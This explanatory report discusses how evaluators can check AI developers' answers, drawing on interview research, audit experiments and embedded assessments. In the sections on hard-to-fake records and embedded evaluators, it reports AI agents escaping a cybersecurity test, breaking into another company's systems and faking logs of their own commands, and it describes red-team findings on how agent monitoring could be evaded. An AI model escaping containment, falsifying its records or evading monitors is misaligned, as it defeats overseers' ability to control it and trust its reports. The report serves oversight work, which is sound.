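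The interviewers were right 48% of the time when they asked only predictable questions and 50% when they added unexpected questions about how the student had planned the task. Unexpected questions about places and times raised their accuracy to 65%, which could still be due to chance. With predictable questions they caught only 20% of the liars, because they believed most people. Others who later read the transcripts did better on the unexpected questions than on the predictable ones. An evaluator should therefore keep a full record of each interview and compare the answers later, rather than rely on an impression formed during the interview.

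### Holding back the evidence

Interviewers can also ask about something they already have evidence of. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) first let 30 police officers, who averaged almost 22 years' experience, question mock suspects however they liked. The officers correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 56.7% of the time.

In a later experiment, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect about money stolen from a briefcase in a shop. The innocent suspects had also visited the shop and touched the briefcase, so the witness reports and fingerprints fitted both innocent and guilty suspects. Half the trainees took a three-hour course that taught them to let the suspect give a free account, then ask specific questions about the evidence without revealing it until the end. For example, an interviewer who knows that a witness saw the suspect's car near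 a crime scene would first ask whether the suspect has a car and where they drove it that day.

Guilty suspects tended to leave out or deny facts that the interviewer could already prove, whereas innocent suspects saw less reason to hide them. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly (35 of 41), and the untrained ones 56.1% (23 of 41). The table shows how an interviewer's verdict of "honest" would change the confidence of an evaluator who was already 90% confident that the person was telling the truth.

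| Who made the judgement | Honest people judged honest | Liars judged honest | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Bond and DePaulo's analysis | 61% | 53% | 1.2 | 91.2% |
| Untrained police trainees | 57% | 45% | 1.3 | 92.0% |
| Trained police trainees | 85% | 14% | 6.0 | 98.2% |

The last row depends on just three liars who fooled a trained interviewer. If three more had done so, the ratio would have halved. The course also told trainees to look for contradictions, so timing was only part of the difference. In a simpler experiment that Hartwig describes, untrained people watched recorded interrogations. They were right a little over 60% of the time when the interrogator revealed the evidence late, and a little over 42% when the interrogator revealed it at the start.

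Oleszkiewicz and Watson combined later experiments in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021). Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. But there were signs that small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, so the true benefit may be smaller.

### How well have the findings held up?

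Asking unexpected questions is part of a "cognitive approach" to lie detection, which tries to make lying more mentally demanding. A 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank found that this approach was 71% accurate, compared with 56% for standard interviews. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. The original analysis had combined people's judgements with statistical classifications made from coded transcripts. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, the reanalysis gave 78% for the statistical classifications but only 62% for the human judgements.

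Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, looked only at human judgements. They found an average accuracy of 60%, or 55% after a correction for bias. Observers who did not know what to look for scored 52%, and those who did scored 76%. The 76% figure is encouraging, but Mac Giolla and Luke warn that researchers may have left weaker results unpublished and have rarely tested what happens when liars prepare for the method.

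Some interviewers ask people to tell their story backwards, because this should be harder for a liar. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated the original experiments with a plan registered in advance and found no support for the technique. Other findings are hard to check. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) reviewed 30 publications on one verbal sign of honesty and concluded that outsiders could not audit the results because the coding rules and raw data were not public.

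The advice to compare answers with evidence has better support than any advice about how liars talk. It also suits evaluators best, because a contradiction between an answer and a log needs an explanation even if nobody lied.

### From students to engineers

Engineers at an AI company are in a different position from the students in these experiments, who know exactly what happened, lie about it within the hour and risk a few pounds. An engineer may be describing a training run from last year that six teams worked on. If the answer contradicts a log, the cause may be a poor memory or a colleague's mistake, as with Anthropic's first answer about its chain of thought. Engineers also have longer to prepare, and the first to be interviewed can warn colleagues about unexpected questions. They have more to lose too, which could make honest staff seem evasive.

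The share of liars is also different. In most experiments, half the participants lie. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the implications of this convention. Suppose that an evaluator interviews 100 employees, five of whom are lying, and does as well as Hartwig's trained interviewers. The evaluator would suspect about four of the five liars and about 14 of the 95 honest employees, so roughly three in four suspicions would be wrong. A suspicious answer is therefore a reason to look for a record, but the evaluator can't publish it as a finding.

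Finally, the experimenters gave interviewers reliable evidence that the suspects did not know about. An AI evaluator gets most of its documents from the developer, so the developer's managers know what the evaluator has. An individual engineer may not, and the evaluator may also have evidence of its own, such as test results or a customer's complaint. But withholding a document for too long can backfire with a cooperative company. It makes sense to ask for the interviewee's account first, then show them the document and let them explain any difference.

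### Iraq's missing growth medium

UN inspectors in Iraq had evidence outside the control of the government they were questioning. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons. Iraq admitted only to a small research programme, and for years the inspectors could not prove otherwise.

The inspectors then obtained import records from Iraq's foreign suppliers. In the late 1980s Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a mixture of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraqi officials said hospitals needed it to diagnose infections, but hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year. Much of it had arrived in large drums, whereas hospital laboratories normally buy small packs because the medium spoils after opening. The inspectors kept asking where about 17 missing tonnes had gone, and none of Iraq's declarations contained a plausible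 answer.

On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, including anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, for an offensive programme, but still denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

The records were useful because they came from the sellers and listed quantities, so the inspectors could check each new explanation with arithmetic. But Iraq admitted only what the records had made hard to deny. It was also under severe economic sanctions, which the Security Council would not lift without the inspectors' approval. No private evaluator has that kind of power over an AI company.

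Iraq's later history shows the opposite problem. Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records and the inspectors could not confirm the claim. Many governments assumed it was hiding stockpiles, but American-led investigators found none after the 2003 invasion. An organisation that has lied before and has poor records may be unable to prove a true answer.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the import records may be a cloud provider's bills. If a company declares three large training runs and the bills show twice the computing those runs would need, an evaluator can ask what used the rest. Failed experiments or customer traffic might explain it, and both should have left logs.

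### Three employees and a release record

Suppose a developer writes on a questionnaire that its safety team can stop any release. An evaluator then interviews three employees separately on the same morning, before they can discuss their answers, and asks each one who can stop a release and when that last happened. The evaluator also obtains the release record.

| Source | Who can stop a release? | When did that last happen? |
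|---|---|---|
| Head of safety testing | "I can." | "In March, after a bad result on a hacking test." |
| Product manager | "Safety advises. The head of product decides." | "In March, because we were short of computing capacity." |
| Engineer who deploys models | "Whoever is on call can pause a rollout." | "Safety has never stopped one, as far as I know." |
| Release record | The head of product gave the approval | Four-day delay in March, with "capacity" as the reason; safety results attached two days after launch |

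All three employees may be honest. The head of safety testing may have asked for a delay in March and assumed that the request caused it, while the engineer may be thinking of technical faults. However, the record and two of the three answers suggest that the safety team can object to a release but can't stop it, so the written answer is probably wrong.

The evaluator could then show the head of safety testing the record and ask for the message that requested the delay. If it exists, the evaluator could ask why the release went ahead before the results were attached. The evaluator could also borrow from the restaurant experiment and ask each employee to draw the steps from a finished model to its release, marking where someone can say no. Staff who have learned the official policy may all name the same committee but put it at different steps.

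Even if all three employees had given the same answer in the same words, the evaluator would still need the record, because they might all have read the same briefing. The employees should also name the model and the date, because two people who both say "March" could mean different releases.

### Interviews by role

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a full assessment built around interviews of this kind. An assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who set the goals to the communities the system affects. A chart shows which role is responsible for which stage of the work, and the assessor questions each person most closely about their own stages. The assessor then collects data, code and documents, and rates both the process and its results on a four-step scale.

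The researchers tried this on two systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private company about a tool that labels business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a system for allocating housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

At the company, a leader said the project came from the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. A form that only the developers filled in could easily have missed these points.

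But the trials did not test whether interviews catch false answers, because the researchers collected none of the data, performance results or documents that their method calls for. One of the systems had already been shut down. All three developers at the agency also designed and deployed its system, so interviewing people in all three roles did not bring in three separate groups. Staff had changed in both projects, and one person found it confusing to recall work from long ago. An expert the researchers consulted said the method was less suited to general-purpose AI, which the leading developers build.

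Some participants suggested replacing interviews with emails to save money. That would let respondents consult colleagues and polish their replies.

Interviews can reveal more when they are checked against records. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) interviewed a woman who had used AI agents to build software for a healthcare practice, and compared her account with six months of project records. Several of the software's monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Someone in her position could have sincerely told an evaluator that the backups were working even if they weren't.

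### Taking the other side

In a red-team interview, the questioner looks for signs that the developer's claim is false. If a developer claims that its safety team can stop a release, the questioner asks "Which release went ahead over an objection?" instead of "Do you listen to objections?", because managers might overrule a team that lacks that power. The follow-up questions vary, which makes answers from different companies harder to compare, so an evaluator can ask everyone the same few questions before improvising.

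Asking such questions takes some courage, as Buchanan and colleagues' experiment with auditors suggested. Someone assigned to play devil's advocate may also be less useful than someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in group experiments published in 2001. The real dissenters prompted others to think more broadly and originally. The devil's advocates had less of this effect, and seemed to lead some people to think up more support for what they already believed.

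These experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether they found real faults. Still, they suggest that a company may not benefit as much from appointing someone to argue against each release as from an employee who has real doubts. An evaluator could ask who opposed the last release and then interview that person.

A premortem can bring out such doubts among people reluctant to criticise a plan. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed, and each person writes down why. At an AI developer, the imagined failure might be that the new model leaked customers' data six months after release. Naming a cause then feels less like disloyalty because it is part of the exercise.

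Advocates of premortems often say that imagining a project has already failed makes people 30% better at correctly identifying why it will fail. *The premortem* traces the figure to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not measure whether those reasons were correct, so when a team lists 13 causes instead of 10, the extra three may be irrelevant.

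*Problems with Premortems* (2021), a conference poster, reports that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Engineers might, for example, list a skilled hacker but leave out a test they skipped. An evaluator could ask each participant for at least one cause that the company could have prevented.

### What keeps staff from speaking

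An employee who knows about a problem may decide it is safer not to mention it. This is more likely when a manager or company lawyer is present, because the employee has to work with them the next day. Joint interviews have some advantages when the people interviewed are equals. Scientific American's *Group Interrogation Reveals Liars* describes an experiment with more than 40 pairs, in which honest pairs interrupted each other four times as often as lying pairs and were much more likely to add to or correct each other's accounts. But engineers may not correct their boss in front of an outsider, so an evaluator should interview people alone first.

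Confidentiality agreements are another barrier. In 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Even if no agreement forbids an answer, an engineer may not know this and will probably not ask the legal department. The company could remove this doubt with a written release that names the evaluator and the subjects staff may discuss.

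The law may not protect employees who give interviews. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks to the authorities or to particular people inside the company. A private evaluator is in neither group, so an employee who speaks to one may have to rely on the employer's goodwill to avoid retaliation.

Anonymity helps, and Kim and colleagues promised it to everyone they interviewed. They even left participants' code numbers off sensitive quotations, so readers cannot tell whether two troubling remarks came from the same person. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people worked on a grading system and the evaluator interviews one of them, the company will know who described a bug in it. Interviewing all four, along with people from neighbouring teams, makes the source harder to identify.

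The choice of interviewee matters as much as what they are allowed to say. METR's interviewee at Anthropic was a volunteer, and volunteers may be more comfortable with the company's record than their colleagues, or more worried about it. An evaluator can avoid that problem by picking names at random from a full staff list. Evaluators can also ask to speak to former employees, who have less to fear from a manager. But former employees may own shares in the company or resent it, and they know nothing about what has happened since they left.

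## Which designs make false or empty answers harder to give?

The best field evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where auditors became far more truthful when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally hires its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. Auditors and managers told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), although a thorough audit would have cost an estimated 20,000 to 40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

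Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. Their sample was all 473 factories in two heavily polluted regions that needed this type of audit. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
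- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without notice.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeat measurements.

The technical team also measured pollution at some factories under the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Average pollution at factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest people.

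The false readings clustered just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the experiment, shows that 73% of the old-system readings for airborne particles fell there, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. An evaluator could look for a similar cluster of test scores just below the threshold set in an AI developer's own safety framework.

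The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy itself helped. They also tested a separate measure, doubling government inspections from about two to four a year. This led to more citations for violations but, in a preliminary analysis, no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that penalties were still too many steps away.

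The package would be harder to apply to AI. A technical team can return to a chimney a week later and measure nearly the same smoke, but nobody can repeat a training run just to check an answer about it. Evaluators can only rerun tests on the finished model and read the logs. Truthful audits also reduced pollution because the regulator punished serious violations. Even so, about three in ten factories under each system submitted no report, and they often went unpunished.

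### Records that are hard to invent

Asking for a record helps most when the record would be hard to fabricate, which depends on its type. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information auditors might use into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and descriptions of controls), operational (incident records, test results and staff interviews) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). Faking six months of logs that agree with the company's other records would take far more work than faking an organisation chart.

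Gomez and colleagues point out that technical information gives better assurance but does more damage if it leaks. A company can let its internal auditors read it and report to the board, but outsiders have less reason to trust auditors who work for the company. The company can also let outside auditors read documents in a clean room, where they can't take copies away.

Even genuine logs can mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing. Evaluators should therefore compare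 an agent's transcript with a record the agent cannot edit, such as the network's traffic log.

### How many answers should an evaluator check?

Suppose a developer gives 30 answers, three of them false, and the evaluator checks five at random. The probability that all five are true is

*27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 ≈ 0.57*

so the evaluator has about a 43% chance of checking at least one false answer. Checking ten raises this to about 72%.

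Both figures assume that the checker recognises every false answer they check, but the record may be incomplete or the checker may not understand it. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of the three false answers if the checker recognises each one only some of the time.

| Answers checked | Recognises every false answer | Recognises half | Recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
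| 5 | 43% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 43% | 19% |
| 15 | 89% | 58% | 27% |
| 30 | 100% | 88% | 49% |

A checker who recognises half of the false answers has to check ten answers to do as well as a perfect checker who checks five. One who recognises only a fifth does little better than either, even after checking all thirty. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from better access and expertise than from checking more answers. The true odds of detection could be worse than the table shows, because a developer that lies will probably do so where the records are poorest.

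The evaluator should choose which answers to check after receiving all of them. Otherwise, the developer could take care over only the answers it knows will be checked. The sample size need not be secret. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the technical team would repeat 20% of visits, but not which ones. If an auditor falsified ten visits, there was about an 89% chance that the team would repeat at least one of them. A developer that fills in one questionnaire a year faces fewer checks, so the evaluator should verify the most important answers every time and sample the rest. If one answer is found to be false, it makes sense to check all of them.

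### Questions the developer has not seen

An evaluator can ask the same twenty questions each year, so that answers remain comparable, and add ten requests for records drawn from a secret bank of a hundred. A developer can still polish its answers to the twenty questions, but keeping good records might be easier than preparing for a hundred possible requests.

The evidence that surprise makes false or empty answers harder to give is indirect. Unexpected questions helped in some interview experiments, but the results were mixed. In Gujarat, auditors could not prepare for a particular repeat visit, but this was only one of several changes made together. Evaluators can also keep the timing of an assessment secret, and Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option.

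When an honest answer takes time to find, a developer that gets a surprise question and has to reply the same afternoon may guess, and so give a sincere but wrong answer. The evaluator could instead reveal the question on Monday and accept the answer on Friday, with a list of the records that staff searched. That gives the developer time to look but not to build up a set of records that should have existed already.

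### Who stands behind an answer?

A signature gives little assurance if the signer doesn't know the facts, and an executive who signs thirty answers from six teams may know little about any of them. It would be better if each team's leader signed that team's answers and named the people they asked, and the executive signed a statement that nobody changed the answers afterwards.

It is unclear how much a signature alone improves answers. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. Larger experiments published in 2020 found no such effect, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data. These studies tested when people sign, so they don't show whether a signature helps at all. A signature can make answers emptier, because someone who is personally liable has a reason to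 write "we take appropriate steps". Signatures therefore work best with questions that rule out such answers.

Letting staff read the answers, as METR asked Anthropic to do, helps only if someone speaks up. If 20 engineers know that an answer is false and each has a 10% chance of telling the evaluator, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, provided they decide independently. Engineers who all fear the same manager do not decide independently, so the true chance could be far lower. Staff should therefore be able to send objections to the evaluator without going through management, and the company should promise in writing not to retaliate. If an answer contains trade secrets, the company can show it only to the teams that already know them.

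Finally, the developer should have to correct answers that turn out wrong or become outdated. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about models to go out of date fastest, and assurance about governance, such as who can approve a release, to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly answer about "our latest model" could be outdated for most of the year. An evaluator could give each answer an expiry date and require the developer to report important changes within, say, two weeks.

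A duty to correct could backfire if evaluators treat every correction as a scandal. Anthropic's correction about its chain of thought weakened its own argument, and a company that expects to be punished for correcting itself may stop looking for errors. Evaluators should penalise a company much less for a quick, voluntary correction than for an error that somebody else finds.

### Rewriting a weak question

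An evaluator can take three steps to make it harder for a developer to give an empty answer to a question such as "Do you monitor the AI agents you use inside the company?"

| Version | Question | How a developer with a serious gap could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Do you monitor the AI agents you use inside the company?" | It monitors some of them and answers "yes" |
| 1. Make it precise | "What share of all agent activity did a monitor check last month? List everything it did not cover." | It reports 99.9% but forgets a category that nobody counted |
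| 2. Request two records | "For a date we will choose, send us the computing cluster's list of agent runs and the monitor's log." | The monitor read every run but missed the harmful behaviour |
| 3. Test the claim | "Let us stage ten harmless imitations of forbidden actions next month, without notice. Then show us which ones the monitor flagged and who reviewed them." | The monitor catches these ten but would miss something subtler |

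The gap left after the first step could occur in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI said monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The second step could reveal such an omission because the cluster's list would contain runs missing from the monitor's log.

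In the third step, the developer no longer writes the answer. The evaluator also knows how many forbidden actions there were, so it is much less likely to miss a false answer. A monitor that catches half of such actions would catch all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. But the evaluator should not demand a perfect score, because even a monitor that catches 80% would catch all ten only 11% of the time.

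Staging the actions takes planning, and staff will spend time on false alarms. At least one senior person has to know about the exercise in case someone responds by shutting down an important system, but must not warn the monitoring team. The evaluator also needs access to the company's working systems, which a questionnaire does not provide.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers who work on making models behave as people intend. The company would have to justify any refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would first examine how the company monitors its agents,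 what it allows them to do and whether its models behave as intended. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Banks and nuclear plants already accept on-site examination.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed the helper agents that other agents started. Changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity and make monitoring much less likely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could not have disclosed these flaws in a questionnaire if its staff did not know about them.

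A visit can still be too short. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators also could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

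Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators work on site. An evaluator may overhear trade secrets or find something that a court later orders the developer to disclose. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes a legal risk that its less open competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards such as supervised workspaces, company laptops and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also note that staff may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. That possibility is a risk for the company, but it is also one of the best reasons to have evaluators on site.

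On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

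OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic is working with two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Several teams bring more expertise than one, but if each sees only its own area, they could all miss a problem that spans two areas.

Anthropic's new terms are a clear change from those of METR's other recent work with the company. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older publication terms.

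| METR's work | Published | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, one interview, a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it; METR signed off the final version |
| Review of the August risk report on misalignment | October 2026 | The company's internal version of the report | Could veto it or redact any part; made no redactions |
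| Assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research | November 2026 | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

### What METR found about Anthropic's research

The third project shows how much more an evaluator can learn with internal access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. The team saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

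METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is an index based on benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

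The public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

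Anthropic had some grounds for its wording, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement may even have been literally true. But "not yet" two could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a reader would prepare very differently for each. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

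Readers of METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have a similar problem. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

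Others could disagree with that judgement, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's reading without making secrets public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

### Who chooses the auditor?

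About a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

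METR's November report is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, since METR published a conclusion that made Anthropic's earlier statement look too reassuring. But friendship may affect which questions an evaluator thinks of asking, and readers would not see that in the report. Rotating staff and having a second team repeat part of the work would help with this. Anthropic also chose its evaluator. METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access, which is valuable to an organisation that studies AI companies. That risk would remain until someone other than Anthropic could guarantee the access.

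A law can require an audit and still leave the choice of auditor to the company. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. Under this wording, the developer hires the auditor.

Gujarat's old system also required audits by law. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, nobody routinely repeated their measurements, and 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance.

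Illinois could assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment works only with enough auditors to choose from, but Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified. Repeat checks would be easier to start with, because a state needs only one other competent team to re-examine a random sample of each auditor's findings.
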